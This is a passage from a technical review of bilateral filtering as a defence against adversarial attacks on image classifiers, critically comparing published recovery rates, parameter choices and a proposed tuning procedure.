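Ratzlaff and Li describe the second column of figures as the success rate of the "top5 parameter predictions" at recovering the original label. This apparently means the share of the network's top-5 accuracy that survives both the attack and the filter, although the wording could also mean that they tried five filters per image. Inception V3's designers reported a top-5 accuracy of 94.4% without any filter, and dividing the top-5 accuracy after filtering by 0.944 gives the recovery figure to within about 0.1 points in every row except PGD, where the gap is 0.7. On this reading, the column measures how often the true label is among the network's top five predictions, which is a lenient test of recovery.

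Results can vary widely between measures, even for one attack on one classifier. Against Momentum FGSM on Inception V3, the filter restored the original label for 97.5% of images when a person chose its parameters. With predicted parameters, 96.4% of images lost the adversarial label, top-5 recovery was 79.1%, top-5 accuracy was 74.6% and top-1 accuracy was 63.1%.

Part of the drop from 97.5% to 63.1% comes from counting correct labels instead of restored original labels. Inception V3's published top-1 accuracy is 78.8%, so about a fifth of its original labels are wrong, and restoring 97.5% of original labels would give an accuracy of only about 77%. The remaining 14 points or so come mainly from replacing the hand-picked parameters with predicted ones.

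Ratzlaff and Li highlight several of these figures. With hand-tuned parameters, they claim to remove more than 90% of adversarial examples in the abstract and to recover 99% in the introduction. With predicted parameters, they claim to remove over 80% of perturbations and defeat the attack in over 95% of cases, but two of the twelve top-5 recovery figures are below 80%, and four of the twelve figures for how often the prediction changed from the adversarial label are below 95%.

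Ratzlaff and Li also call their results significantly better than those of a plain averaging filter. Li and Li had tested one in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics* (2016), on adversarial images that their detector had caught. A 3-by-3 average raised accuracy from almost 0 to 73.0%, and a 5-by-5 average raised it to 68.0%. Accuracy on the unperturbed originals was 86.5%, so the smaller filter restored 84% of the accuracy lost to the attack. Against L-BFGS, an attack that Li and Li also studied, Ratzlaff and Li's bilateral filter with predicted parameters restored 81% of Inception V3's top-1 accuracy. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different images and networks, but it shows no clear advantage for the bilateral filter. An advantage appears only when the 97.8% achieved with hand-tuned parameters is compared with Li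 and Li's 73.0%.

Filtering lowered Inception V3's top-1 accuracy on clean images by 7.1 points, from 78.8% to 71.7%. Accuracy on filtered adversarial images was almost the same, at 71.0% for FGSM and 71.6% for PGD, so the filter's effect on clean images accounts for nearly all of the accuracy that filtering failed to restore for these two attacks. Most of the remaining errors were ones the network also makes on clean images without the filter.

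Whether the filter is worth using depends on the share of pictures that are adversarial, a. Suppose that every FGSM image fools the classifier without the filter, that 71% get their true label with it, and that all errors are equally harmful. The filter then gains 71a points of accuracy on adversarial pictures and loses 7.1(1 − a) on the rest. These are equal when a is about 0.09, or one picture in eleven. Below that share, the filter causes more errors than it prevents, but it might still be worth using if adversarial errors were much more harmful than ordinary ones.

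### The oracle choice behind the highest figures

The recovery rates of 94 to 99% come from searching by hand for filter parameters that restored each image's original label. This search requires knowing the original label. A deployed system receives only the perturbed image, so it cannot choose parameters this way.

The grid of three windows, three spatial widths and three range widths contains 27 filters, and an image counts as recovered if any of them works. This can make a mediocre filter look excellent. If each setting restored the label of 20% of images, and did so independently of the others, at least one of the 27 would succeed on

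1 − 0.8²⁷ ≈ 99.8%

of images. Real settings are far from independent, since two similar filters will mostly succeed and fail on the same pictures, so the true inflation is smaller. Its size would be easy to find by reporting the recovery rate of each of the 27 filters on its own, next to the rate for the best choice per image.

A second check would search for a wrong label instead of the original one. Filtering can move an image away from its original label as well as back to it, and with 27 attempts some setting may give an image a label it never had. If the search often reached, for example, the classifier's second-ranked label for the clean image, then reaching the original label would be weaker evidence that the filter had removed the perturbation.

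The oracle figure shows that, for almost every image, at least one simple filter keeps enough of the picture and removes enough of the perturbation for the classifier to output the original label again. The upper limit for any rule that picks one of these 27 filters is therefore 94 to 99%. The predicted parameters fell 7 to 23 points short of that limit, even though the second experiment had the easier top-5 target.

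### The 2019 transfer test

*Smooth Adversarial Examples* (2019), which is mainly about making adversarial perturbations harder to see, reports a less favourable result. The journal version, Zhang et al. (2020), gives the same figures for the bilateral filter.

They computed perturbations against plain Inception V3 and then gave the images to a copy of the network with a bilateral filter in front of it, so the attacker was unaware of the filter, as in Ratzlaff and Li's test. The filter had a spatial width of 0.5 pixels and a range width of 0.2 for every image. The images came from the 1,000 used in the 2017 contest. Inception V3 labels 96% of that set correctly, and only correctly labelled images counted. An attack succeeded if the filtered network gave any wrong label.

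| Attack | Success through the filter | Mean L2 change (scale 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 77% | 5.13 |
| Iterative FGSM | 82% | 5.12 |
| PGD with an L2 limit | 100% | 5.14 |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 82% | 4.75 |
| Smoothed PGD | 95% | 5.13 |
| Smoothed Carlini-Wagner | 68% | 2.91 |

At best, the filter kept the true label for about a third of the images, and against PGD it kept none. The same attacks succeeded only 1 to 12% of the time against an adversarially trained Inception V3, even though most of them could change the image about twice as much.

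The last two rows are the paper's own attacks. Smoothed Carlini-Wagner searches for a perturbation that is smooth wherever the picture is smooth. It replaces the perturbation r with S(z), where z is free to take any values and S is a smoothing operation built from the original image, and then minimises

λ‖S(z)‖² + loss(x + S(z))

S spreads each value of z mostly among neighbouring pixels that look alike in the original. The result is nearly constant across a patch of sky but can jump at the sky's edge. Like the bilateral filter, S divides by the total weight, so it leaves a constant unchanged. S depends only on the original image, so it stays fixed and linear during the search, and the gradients remain easy to compute. The smoothed attack took 205 seconds per image, compared with 47 for the ordinary attack.

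A perturbation of this kind should largely survive a bilateral filter, because the pixels that the filter averages together have all changed by about the same amount. The table seems to contradict this, since both smoothed attacks succeeded less often than their ordinary versions. For Carlini-Wagner, this is because the smoothed attack changed the images much less, by 2.91 on average against 4.75. Counting only successes with an L2 change of at most 5, the smoothed attack succeeded on 67% of all the pictures and the ordinary one on 50%. The ordinary attack overtook it only with larger changes, which Zhang et al. describe as clearly visible.

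For PGD, the perturbations from the two versions had the same average size, and smoothing lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to 95%. The smoothed version only smooths the gradient at each step, and the smoothed gradient can point in a direction that hardly raises the loss. So smoothness helps a perturbation get through the filter only if making it smooth doesn't weaken its effect on the classifier too much.

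Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues (2020), in *SmoothFool*, found a larger advantage for smooth perturbations against other defences. Their attack takes the direction in which DeepFool would move the image, blurs it with a Gaussian filter, and moves the image along the blurred direction until the classifier's label changes. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32 colour images, against a neural network trained to remove perturbations. The attacker did not know about this defence. DeepFool's images still fooled the classifier 11.2% of the time, while the smooth images fooled it between 43.7% and 66.2% of the time, with higher rates for more blur.

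Smoothness may not be the only reason these perturbations are hard to remove. A blurred perturbation no longer takes the shortest path to the decision boundary, so the attack has to change the image more to cross it. With a blur width of 2 pixels, the average change on the same network was 1.60, more than seven times DeepFool's 0.21, and larger perturbations are harder to remove whether or not they are smooth. Dabouei and colleagues did not test a bilateral filter.

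### Why the two results differ

The choice of measure explains little of the gap. Zhang et al. count only images that the classifier gets right, so the nearest equivalent in the 2018 tables is top-1 accuracy after filtering divided by the unfiltered clean accuracy of 78.8%. For Inception V3, that ratio is 80 to 91%, which would correspond to attack success of 9 to 20%, compared with the 68 to 100% that Zhang et al. found.

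How far the attacks went past the decision boundary explains more. Suppose an attack moves the classifier's scores k times as far as it needs to reach the boundary, and the filter leaves a fraction s of that movement. If the classifier behaves roughly linearly, and if the filter does no other damage, the original label comes back when

s · k < 1

DeepFool overshoots the decision boundary by 2%, so k is 1.02 and the filter needs to remove only about 2% of the perturbation's effect, which almost any smoothing will do.

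For the PGD images of Zhang et al., by contrast, k is about 2.9 (5.14/1.80), so the filter would have to leave less than 35% of the effect. In the transfer test, the attack changed every image by an L2 distance of 5.14. In another test, they ran the attack with several L2 limits and kept the smallest change that worked for each image, which averaged 1.80 on Inception V3.

A bilateral filter with a spatial width of 0.5 is too weak to restore the original labels of the PGD images. The spatial factor is 0.135 for a neighbour beside the centre pixel and 0.018 for a diagonal one, so even in a flat area the centre pixel has 62% of the total weight. If the perturbation's signs are random, about 64% of its strength survives. By this estimate, most of the PGD images should have stayed adversarial, and all of them did.

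The Carlini-Wagner result fits this pattern less well. Zhang et al. set the margin κ to zero, which should produce images just past the boundary, yet 82% of them remained adversarial after filtering. A zero margin does not guarantee a minimal change, however. Against unfiltered Inception V3, their Carlini-Wagner images had an average L2 change of 4.91, nearly three times the average for PGD. This surprised Zhang et al., who suspected that the cause was how the attack's optimiser handles the penalty on the size of the change. By comparison, the L2 Carlini-Wagner images of Xu and colleagues had an average change of 1.03, and a median filter restored the original label for most of them.

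Ratzlaff and Li's minimal-change images were altered even less. Their tables give an average L2 change on Inception V3 of 0.43 for DeepFool and 0.67 for L-BFGS, while the captions of their example images give 0.09 and 0.025. If these distances refer to pixels running from −1 to 1, they should be halved before comparing them with the other distances. Either way, recovering the original label from such images is much easier than the task Zhang et al. set.

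Differences in attack strength cannot explain the different recovery rates for the remaining attacks, because Ratzlaff and Li reported better recovery from a stronger FGSM attack. Their attack changed each value by 38 grey levels. For a 299-by-299 colour image, the size Inception V3 takes, that change has an L2 norm of about 78 when pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1. The FGSM changes in Zhang et al. had an average L2 norm of 5.13, or about 2.5 grey levels per value. Their stated epsilon of 0.1255 does not match that average, since it would give an L2 norm of about 65, but even this is below 78.

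For FGSM, filter strength is a likely reason. Ratzlaff and Li found that one-step attacks needed larger windows and spatial widths than Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool did. Their largest option, a 7-pixel window with a spatial width of 3, leaves about 15% of a random-sign perturbation in a flat area if the range width is large enough for all the neighbours to count. The filter in the transfer test leaves 64%. The stronger filter also removes much of the picture, which is tolerable when someone can check whether each image's label came back, but much less so when the filter is a fixed setting.

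Filter strength does not explain the difference for Carlini-Wagner. Ratzlaff and Li removed these perturbations using windows of 3 to 5 pixels and both filter widths below 1, which on their grid means 0.5. Their spatial width was therefore the same as Zhang et al.'s.

The range widths were also close when converted to the same scale. A range width of 0.5 on pixels from −1 to 1 is 0.25 on pixels from 0 to 1, or 64 grey levels, compared with 51 in the transfer test. With either width, neighbours that differ by 5 grey levels get a range factor above 0.99. Pixel scale would matter only if one of the programs had filtered images on a different scale from the one its authors state. For example, a range width of 0.5 on pixels from 0 to 255 would be half a grey level, and the filter would do almost nothing.

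The two papers differ most on PGD. Ratzlaff and Li ran it for 40 steps with a limit of 38 grey levels, which should push an image far past the decision boundary. Yet when a network predicted the filter's parameters, Inception V3 labelled 71.6% of the filtered images correctly, only 0.1 percentage points less than on clean images. Xu and colleagues tested BIM, a close relative of PGD, with much smaller changes to the images, and a median filter restored only 28% of them. A stronger filter might explain some of the difference, but one strong enough to cancel Ratzlaff and Li's perturbation should also have lowered accuracy on clean images by more than 7 points, unless the predicting network chose much weaker filters for those images. The 71.6% result needs independent replication more than any other 2018 figure.

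### Later tests

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2018 recovery experiment in 2025 or 2026. Stalder and colleagues, who published the most recent work on the filter, measured accuracy on true labels and applied the filter during both training and testing. On CIFAR-10, the filter alone lowered clean accuracy from 74.5% to 69.0%, and the network labelled 1.0% of images correctly under an L-infinity attack. Because the network was trained on filtered images, these figures do not show how often an existing classifier would return to its original labels.

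Ahmed, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) report the closest thing to an independent recovery test in *A Comprehensive Review of Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning*. They attacked a network that sorts medical images into ten types of bone fracture, using 100 images per attack, and then applied several standard filters without retraining the network. The table gives the percentage of adversarial images that each filter restored. The SimBA attack queries the classifier and needs no gradients, and the pixel attack changes only a few pixels.

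| Attack | Bilateral | Median | Gaussian | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 6 | 34 | 17 | 36 |
| BIM | 19 | 1 | 1 | 17 |
| DeepFool | 8 | 9 | 5 | 8 |
| FGSM | 34 | 1 | 7 | 22 |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 49 | 71 | 57 | 83 |
| Pixel attack | 52 | 98 | 92 | 90 |
| Average | 28 | 35.7 | 29.8 | 42.7 |

(Total variation denoising looks for an image close to the input with as little pixel-to-pixel change as possible.)

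Ahmed and colleagues define success in one place as restoring the original prediction and in another as correct classification. The two definitions are nearly equivalent here because the network classified about 99% of clean images correctly. A bigger concern is that the pixel attack fooled the network on only 61% of the images, and it is unclear whether the other 39% count as restored. With 100 images, each figure also has a margin of error of up to 10 points.

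The bilateral filter did best on BIM and FGSM, the two attacks with a fixed budget, and worst of the four filters on SimBA, Carlini-Wagner and the pixel attack. Its weak result on the pixel attack was expected because it leaves isolated pixels almost unchanged. The DeepFool results are harder to explain, since DeepFool images should lie just past the decision boundary, yet no filter restored the original label on more than 9% of them.

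One possible cause is that the filters themselves changed the labels. The average pixel of a Carlini-Wagner image differed from the original by 0.0025 before bilateral filtering and by 0.022 after it, so the filtered image was about nine times as far from the original as the attacked image. For the pixel attack, the factor was about 65. After median filtering, the difference for Carlini-Wagner images was only 0.006. Fracture lines are thin and often faint, and a bilateral filter with a large range width could easily smooth them away. Ahmed and colleagues did not report the network's accuracy on clean images after filtering, which would have separated the filter's damage from the effect of the perturbation it failed to remove.

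## Choosing the filter's parameters

A bilateral filter has four settings, which are the window size, the spatial width, the range width and the number of passes. A filter that is too weak leaves the perturbation in place, and one that is too strong removes detail the classifier needs. Because the formula multiplies the spatial and range factors, a large value for one width has little effect while the other is small.

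### Window size and spatial width

The window determines which neighbours the filter can use, and the spatial width determines how much the distant ones count. Their joint effect on noise that is independent from pixel to pixel is easy to calculate for a flat area, ignoring the range weights. If the noise has standard deviation s, the filtered noise has standard deviation

s · √(Σ w(q)²) / Σ w(q)

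With a 3-by-3 window and σₛ = 0.5, the centre pixel has weight 1, its four horizontal and vertical neighbours 0.135 each and its four diagonal neighbours 0.018 each. The weights sum to 1.615 and their squares to 1.075, so the filter leaves √1.075 / 1.615, or 64%, of the noise amplitude. The table gives this percentage for several combinations of window and spatial width, including those Ratzlaff and Li used.

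| Window | σₛ = 0.5 | σₛ = 1 | σₛ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 pixels | 64 | 35 | 33 |
| 5 pixels | 64 | 29 | 20 |
| 7 pixels | 64 | 28 | 15 |

If the window is too small for the spatial width σₛ, it leaves out pixels that would help average away the noise. With σₛ = 3, a 3-pixel window would leave about 33% of the noise, compared with about 9% for a window large enough to hold all the significant weights. Making the window larger than that adds computation and barely changes the result. With σₛ = 0.5, for example, the pixels outside the central 3-by-3 block hold about 0.1% of the total weight.

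Against Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, Ratzlaff and Li used windows of 3 to 5 pixels and set both the spatial and range widths to 0.5, which leaves 64% of independent noise. Against one-step attacks such as FGSM, they used a 7-pixel window and a spatial width of 3 and kept the range width at 0.5, which leaves 15%. They report that larger windows did not help against Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool. If the spatial width stayed at 0.5, this result is not evidence about the attacks, because a larger window would have produced almost exactly the same image.

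Ratzlaff and Li describe the two groups as iterative and one-step attacks, but the size of the perturbation probably matters more than the number of steps. Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool search for the smallest change that alters the classifier's label. PGD is also iterative, yet it can change an image as much as FGSM does, so settings for "iterative" attacks should be tested on PGD before they are used against it.

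Research on ordinary photographic noise suggests a spatial width between these two. In *Multiresolution Bilateral Filtering for Image Denoising*, Zhang and Gunturk (2008) added random noise of various strengths to 200 images, filtered them with many combinations of widths and measured the mean squared difference from the originals. The best spatial width was roughly 1.5 to 2.1 pixels and depended little on the strength of the noise. Larger values smoothed the pictures too much. A filtered image can be close to the original in pixel values without regaining its original label, so this range is only a starting point for a defence.

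### Range width and pixel scale

The range width sets which brightness differences the filter treats as noise and which as edges. Zhang and Gunturk found that it matters more than the spatial width. If the range width is smaller than the noise, noisy pixels differ too much from their neighbours to be averaged with them, so they stay as they are. If it is much larger, the filter blurs across edges.

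In Zhang and Gunturk's experiments, the best range width was roughly proportional to the standard deviation of the noise. The multiplier fell from 2.56 to 2.16 to 1.97 as the spatial width increased. *Bilateral Filtering* (Paris, Kornprobst and colleagues, 2009) cites a similar rule from Liu and colleagues, who recommend a range width of 1.95 times the local noise level. Zhang and Gunturk caution that no single value suits all images, and the best values varied more between images as the noise grew stronger.

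The rule gives very different range widths for different adversarial attacks. An FGSM attack that changes every value by 38 grey levels has a standard deviation of about 38, so the rule suggests a range width of 75 to 98 levels. The largest change in each of Ratzlaff and Li's DeepFool images averaged 0.015 on pixels from −1 to 1, or about 2 grey levels, so the rule suggests a range width of at most 5 levels. Ratzlaff and Li used a range width of 0.5, or 64 grey levels, which is slightly below what the rule suggests for the FGSM images and more than ten times what it suggests for the DeepFool images.

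A very narrow range width can make the filter enlarge a perturbation. The filter's derivative showed that this can happen where brightness climbs by more than one range width from each pixel to the next. At a range width of 5 grey levels, many ordinary soft edges are that steep.

The 15% figure for the stronger 2018 filter is also too low for large perturbations. Suppose an attacker randomly adds or subtracts 38 grey levels at each pixel in a flat grey area. Neighbours with opposite signs then differ by 76 levels, and with a range width of 64 levels their range factor is 0.49. The filter therefore averages each pixel mainly with neighbours that have the same error, and about 40% of the perturbation survives. For the DeepFool images, the range factor is close to 1, so the 64% estimate still holds.

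A range width has no meaning without the pixel scale. The table shows the effect of a range width of 0.5 on four common scales, for a step of 100 grey levels in a greyscale image. The last row assumes that pixel values have been normalised by subtracting the mean and dividing by a standard deviation of 0.225, which is typical for ImageNet.

| Pixel values | σᵣ = 0.5 in grey levels | Range factor across the step |
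|---|---|---|
| 0 to 255 | 0.5 | 0.00 |
| −1 to 1 | 64 | 0.29 |
| 0 to 1 | 128 | 0.74 |
| Standardised | 29 | 0.002 |

On pixels from 0 to 1, the filter hardly notices the edge.

A range width of 0.5 protects only strong edges, even on Ratzlaff and Li's own scale of −1 to 1. With a 7-pixel window and σₛ = 3, the filter reduces a 100-level step in a grey image to 66 levels, measured between the two pixels on either side of the edge. It reduces a 50-level step, for which the range factor is 0.74, to 16 levels. A plain Gaussian blur of the same width would leave 9, so at this edge strength the filter is closer to a blur than to an edge-preserving filter. Edges survive better in colour images if all three channels change together, because the colour distance is then √3 times as large. A 50-level step in all three channels keeps about 28 levels.

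The filter's effect also depends on how the program measures colour distance. Kornia, an image-processing library, offers the sum of the absolute channel differences (l1), which is the default and matches the library OpenCV, and the Euclidean distance (l2), which matches Matlab. If two neighbouring pixels differ by 0.06 in every channel, their distance is 0.18 by l1 and 0.10 by l2. With a range width of 0.1, the range factor is then 0.20 for l1 and 0.58 for l2. Stalder and colleagues built their filter from Kornia functions, so anyone copying their settings needs to check which distance the code uses.

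### Number of passes

Running the filter more than once smooths the image further, as does increasing the range width. Paris and colleagues note that a large range width tends to blur edges, while repeated filtering keeps strong edges and removes weaker details. In their example, repeated passes with a range width of 0.1, on pixel values from 0 to 1, kept the outline of a roof and removed its tiles.

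Stalder and colleagues rely on many mild passes. The first pass uses a larger window and a wider range width than the others. They used these settings on CIFAR-10, where pixels run from 0 to 1, and on Imagenet10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet:

| Dataset | Pass | Window | σₛ | σᵣ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | first | 5 | 10 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | later | 3 | 10 | 0.05 |
| Imagenet10 | first | 5 | 50 | 10 |
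| Imagenet10 | later | 3 | 50 | 0.5 |

On CIFAR-10, the spatial width of 10 is so large relative to these windows that every spatial factor is above 0.96. In practice, the window size and the number of passes therefore determine how far the filter reaches.

In a flat area, again ignoring the range weights, many passes together act much like one Gaussian blur whose squared width is the sum of the squared widths of the separate blurs. An equal average over 5 by 5 pixels adds 2 to this sum, and one over 3 by 3 pixels adds 2/3. Ten passes, the first 5 by 5 and the rest 3 by 3, therefore give 2 + 9 · 2/3 = 8, or a Gaussian width of √8 ≈ 2.8 pixels, which leaves about 10% of independent pixel noise. Fifty passes give a width of 5.9 pixels and leave 5%, and a hundred give 8.2 pixels and leave 3%.

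The extra passes therefore remove little more of the fine noise, but they do remove longer waves. About a third of a wave with a wavelength of 12 pixels remains after ten passes, and almost none after a hundred. That wavelength is more than a third of the width of a 32-pixel image, so a hundred passes can also erase large parts of the object unless edges protect them. At σᵣ = 0.05, a step of 25 grey levels has a range factor of about 0.15, which allows little blending across the step in a single pass, but over many passes the two sides gradually merge.

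Starting with a wider range width makes sense against a perturbation of 8 grey levels, the usual limit on CIFAR-10. If the perturbation shifts two neighbouring pixels by the full 8 levels in opposite directions in all three channels, their Euclidean colour distance is 0.11. The range factor is then 0.55 at σᵣ = 0.1, but only 0.09 at σᵣ = 0.05. The first pass shrinks these differences, so later passes can smooth what is left with a narrower width, which blurs fewer edges.

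The defence also adds random noise before filtering, with a variance of 0.032, or a standard deviation of about 46 grey levels. Under Zhang and Gunturk's rule, the range width would have to be at least 0.35 to remove noise this strong. With a width of 0.1, two neighbours in a flat area have an average range factor of only about 0.05 on the first pass if the distance is Euclidean. The filter would then act much more weakly on the noisy image than on a clean one.

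The number of passes can differ between training and use. Stalder and colleagues trained their standard CIFAR-10 network with 10 passes. Testing it with 50 passes instead of 10 raised accuracy under FGSM from 33.9% to 43.9% and lowered clean accuracy only from 67.9% to 67.4%. Their larger networks used 10 or 20 passes in training and 50 to 100 afterwards.

Even within one paper, the settings did not carry over from CIFAR-10 to Imagenet10. If the Imagenet10 images also ran from 0 to 1, the range width of 10 was far larger than any possible colour difference, and the first pass was simply a 5-by-5 average. The later range width of 0.5 was ten times the CIFAR-10 value.

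### How accuracy rises and falls with smoothing

Tang and colleagues measured the effect of filter strength on many more images than most studies of filtering use. They took all 39,156 ImageNet validation images that the network ResNet-152 labelled correctly, so each original label was also the true label. They attacked these images with 20 steps of PGD at an epsilon of 0.01 or 0.05, which is about 3 or 13 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The attacker did not know about the filters.

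In tests of four smoothing methods, including the bilateral filter, accuracy with all four first rose and then fell as the smoothing got stronger. For the bilateral filter, strength meant the diameter of its window. Accuracy peaks when extra smoothing starts to remove more of the information the classifier needs than of the perturbation's effect. A search that stops at the first satisfactory setting can therefore miss the best one.

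Each method's parameters were tuned one after another, with the best value found so far kept at each step. This is fast, but it can miss good combinations when the parameters interact, as the bilateral filter's two widths do. The PGD images were also stored as JPEG files, so compression may have removed part of the perturbations before filtering.

Next they fixed each filter at its best setting and varied the number of PGD steps from 1 to 100. Without a filter, accuracy fell and then stayed low. With a filter, it fell at first but then rose again as the attack took more steps. (From 50 steps onwards they used a subset of 5,000 images to save time.)

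Tang and colleagues explain both curves geometrically, arguing that the attack and the filter move the image along different paths and that going too far along either can be counterproductive. Another likely reason is that a long attack fits the perturbation closely to the unfiltered classifier. Dong and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why ordinary iterative attacks transfer poorly to other networks, and a classifier with a filter in front of it is in effect another network. When the attacker is unaware of the filter, the attack with the most steps is not necessarily the hardest test, so an evaluation should try several step counts.

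### A different strength for each image

Adversarial images differ in how much smoothing they need. To find out how much it could help to choose the amount for each image, Tang and colleagues used anisotropic diffusion, a method related to the bilateral filter. Each pass moves every pixel's value slightly towards those of its neighbours, but less where the brightness changes steeply. They applied up to 30 passes to each adversarial image and counted it as recovered if any number of passes gave the correct label.

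| PGD epsilon | Same number of passes for all | Best number for each image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 72.2% | 83.6% |
| 0.05 | 55.5% | 70.1% |

The second column is an oracle choice, since it requires knowing the correct label. Tang and colleagues call it an upper bound and leave a practical stopping rule to future work. A practical rule could gain at most 11 to 15 points over a fixed number of passes, and would probably gain less. It would also have to recognise clean images, which need no passes.

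Ratzlaff and Li attempted such a rule in 2018 by training a small network to predict the window size, spatial width and range width from the image. A Sobel filter first measures how quickly the colour changes horizontally and vertically. Ratzlaff and Li expected these changes to be larger in adversarial images than in natural ones. The network receives the filter's maps together with the image and passes them through three convolutional layers with 64, 128 and 256 filters, followed by a pooling layer and a layer of 64 units. It then scores each candidate combination of parameters, and the defence uses the one with the highest score.

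To train the network, the researchers made 1,000 images with each attack and searched for filter parameters that restored each image's original label. Several combinations often worked, so they recorded up to ten per image. Using known labels here is legitimate because the finished network does not need them. But the test images came from the same kinds of attack as the training images, so the results do not show how well the network would handle a new attack. The training set also seems to have contained no clean images, so the network had no examples where little or no smoothing was best. This may partly explain why the filter lowered accuracy on clean images by about 7 points.

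Colour changes are also an imperfect sign of an attack, because grass and fur produce large ones without any perturbation, and a smooth perturbation adds very little. Ratzlaff and Li did not report results for one fixed setting on the same images, which would have shown how much predicting the parameters helped.

In *AdvFilter*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict a separate set of averaging weights for each pixel, without requiring the weights to follow the bilateral formula. They trained it to make filtered adversarial images match the clean originals, using 5,000 ImageNet images attacked by PGD at twelve strengths from 0.0001 to 0.5 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

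The choice of training attacks had a large effect. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy, in per cent, on attacked versions of the 1,000 images from the 2017 contest. The attacks did not use knowledge of the filter. Epsilon is in grey levels.

| Filter | Clean | 0.26 | 0.77 | 2.6 | 7.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3 | 26.8 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained on all strengths | 92.8 | 48.4 | 4.5 | 0.4 | 3.1 |
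| Trained on strong attacks only | 79.1 | 75.8 | 69.4 | 52.5 | 29.8 |
| Two filters combined | 92.3 | 76.8 | 29.5 | 3.4 | 7.4 |

Training on strong attacks produced a filter that worked far better against attacks of 0.77 to 7.7 grey levels but lowered accuracy on clean images by 12 points. Training on all strengths preserved clean accuracy but gave little protection. The attacks had changed many of those training images so little that the filter could do well by barely altering them.

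Huang and colleagues tried to get both advantages by training two sets of filters and a network that mixes their outputs pixel by pixel. This network uses the largest weight in each pixel's filter, which depends on the strength of the attack. The combined filter kept clean accuracy high and did well against changes of 0.26 grey levels, though rounding to whole grey levels would usually undo changes that small. At 2.6 grey levels, a modest attack, a filter trained on strong attacks restored more than half of the labels, but the combined filter was almost useless, evidently because it is hard to determine how much smoothing an image needs.

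Unlike a fixed setting, a network that chooses the filter strength can itself be attacked, since an informed attacker can design a perturbation that makes it choose badly. *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (2024) demonstrates this for a related defence, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the most common label. A selector network chose the noise strength for each image, and PGD attacks against the unprotected selector were effective. Protecting the selector with median smoothing improved accuracy under attack but slightly lowered accuracy on clean images.

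### Learning the widths by gradient descent

Training can also find one pair of widths for all images. *Ultra Low-Parameter Denoising*, a 2022 paper on computed tomography scans, does this with a bilateral filter whose widths are trainable. *Ultra Low-Parameter Denoising* (2022) derives how the output changes with each width. In the notation used for the filter's formula above, the result for the range width is

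∂BF/∂σᵣ = (1/W) · Σ w(q) · (I(q) − BF) · (I(q) − I(p))² / σᵣ³

The derivative for the spatial width has the same form, with the squared distance ‖p − q‖² in place of the squared brightness difference and σₛ³ in place of σᵣ³. Combining these derivatives with the gradient of a loss function shows whether to widen or narrow the filter. A neighbour with negligible weight contributes almost nothing to the sum, so training that starts from a very narrow range width may hardly change the widths. This method cannot adjust the window size or the number of passes, which are whole numbers, so they still require a search.

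*Learning Sparse High Dimensional Filters* (Jampani, Kiefel and Gehler, 2015) replaces the fixed Gaussian shape with weights learned from data, using the permutohedral lattice. This makes the filter more flexible, but in a defence it also raises the risk of overfitting to the attacks used in training, as happened with the per-pixel filters of Huang and colleagues.

### A tuning procedure

For a classifier already in use, the simplest sound approach is to choose one filter setting for all images. The following procedure chooses that setting, assuming attackers don't know about the filter.

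1. Fix everything that changes the meaning of the parameters: the pixel scale, the colour distance, and whether the filter runs before or after resizing. A spatial width of 2 pixels covers a much larger part of the scene on a small image than on a large one.

2. Set aside two random samples of images that the classifier did not train on, one for tuning and one for the final test. Draw them before looking at any results. Tang and colleagues found that accuracy after filtering ranged from below 20% for some ImageNet classes to almost 100% for others, and they could pick more than 20,000 images on which a chosen filter scored 100%. Sample size matters too: with 1,000 images and a recovery rate of 70%, the margin of error is about 3 points.

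3. Attack both samples with several methods, including minimal-change and fixed-budget attacks, at several strengths and step counts. Save the results as ordinary image files without lossy compression and keep only those that still fool the classifier.

4. Decide how much clean accuracy the application can afford to lose, for example 2 points. Run every candidate filter on the clean tuning images and discard those that exceed the limit. This needs no adversarial images and removes many settings cheaply. A limit of 2 points would have ruled out both the predicted filters of Ratzlaff and Li and the strong filter of Huang and colleagues.

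5. Search the remaining settings on a grid, varying the widths together. A reasonable start is a spatial width of 0.5 to 3 pixels, a window that extends about two spatial widths on each side, and a range width of one to three times the expected perturbation, with between one and ten passes. If the best setting lies at the end of a range, extend the range, since accuracy may not have reached its peak.

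6. For each setting, calculate the recovery rate separately for every attack and choose the setting with the best result on its worst attack. An average could hide complete failure against one of them. If some attacks are much more likely than others in practice, weight them accordingly.

7. Run the chosen filter once on the test sample, adding at least one attack that played no part in the tuning, and report the recovery rate for each attack together with clean accuracy before and after filtering. If the results are disappointing, further tuning requires a new test sample, because repeated adjustments would gradually fit the filter to the old one.

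## Whether preserving edges helps, and how results differ between classifiers

A bilateral filter has more settings than a simple average and takes longer to compute, so it is worth using only if it restores more labels than the average does. It keeps the outlines of objects sharp, which should help the classifier. But it leaves more of the perturbation beside edges and wherever the perturbation is strong enough to look like an edge. Only a few experiments have compared it with other filters on the same attacked images.

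### Seven filters on the same images

Tang and colleagues ran the largest comparison, smoothing their 39,156 attacked ImageNet photographs in seven ways. Three were the common mean, median and Gaussian filters. The bilateral filter, anisotropic diffusion and non-local means are designed to preserve edges, as is modified curvature motion at some settings. This last method treats a colour image as a surface in five dimensions, two for position and three for colour, and smooths it by gradually shrinking the surface's area.

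The four best filters were anisotropic diffusion, modified curvature motion, the bilateral filter and the mean filter. Accuracy with the median filter, the Gaussian filter and non-local means was 20 to 30% lower. The mean filter, which ignores edges, therefore performed about as well as the best edge-preserving filters, while one edge-preserving filter did much worse. Smoothing the three colour channels together worked no better than smoothing them separately.

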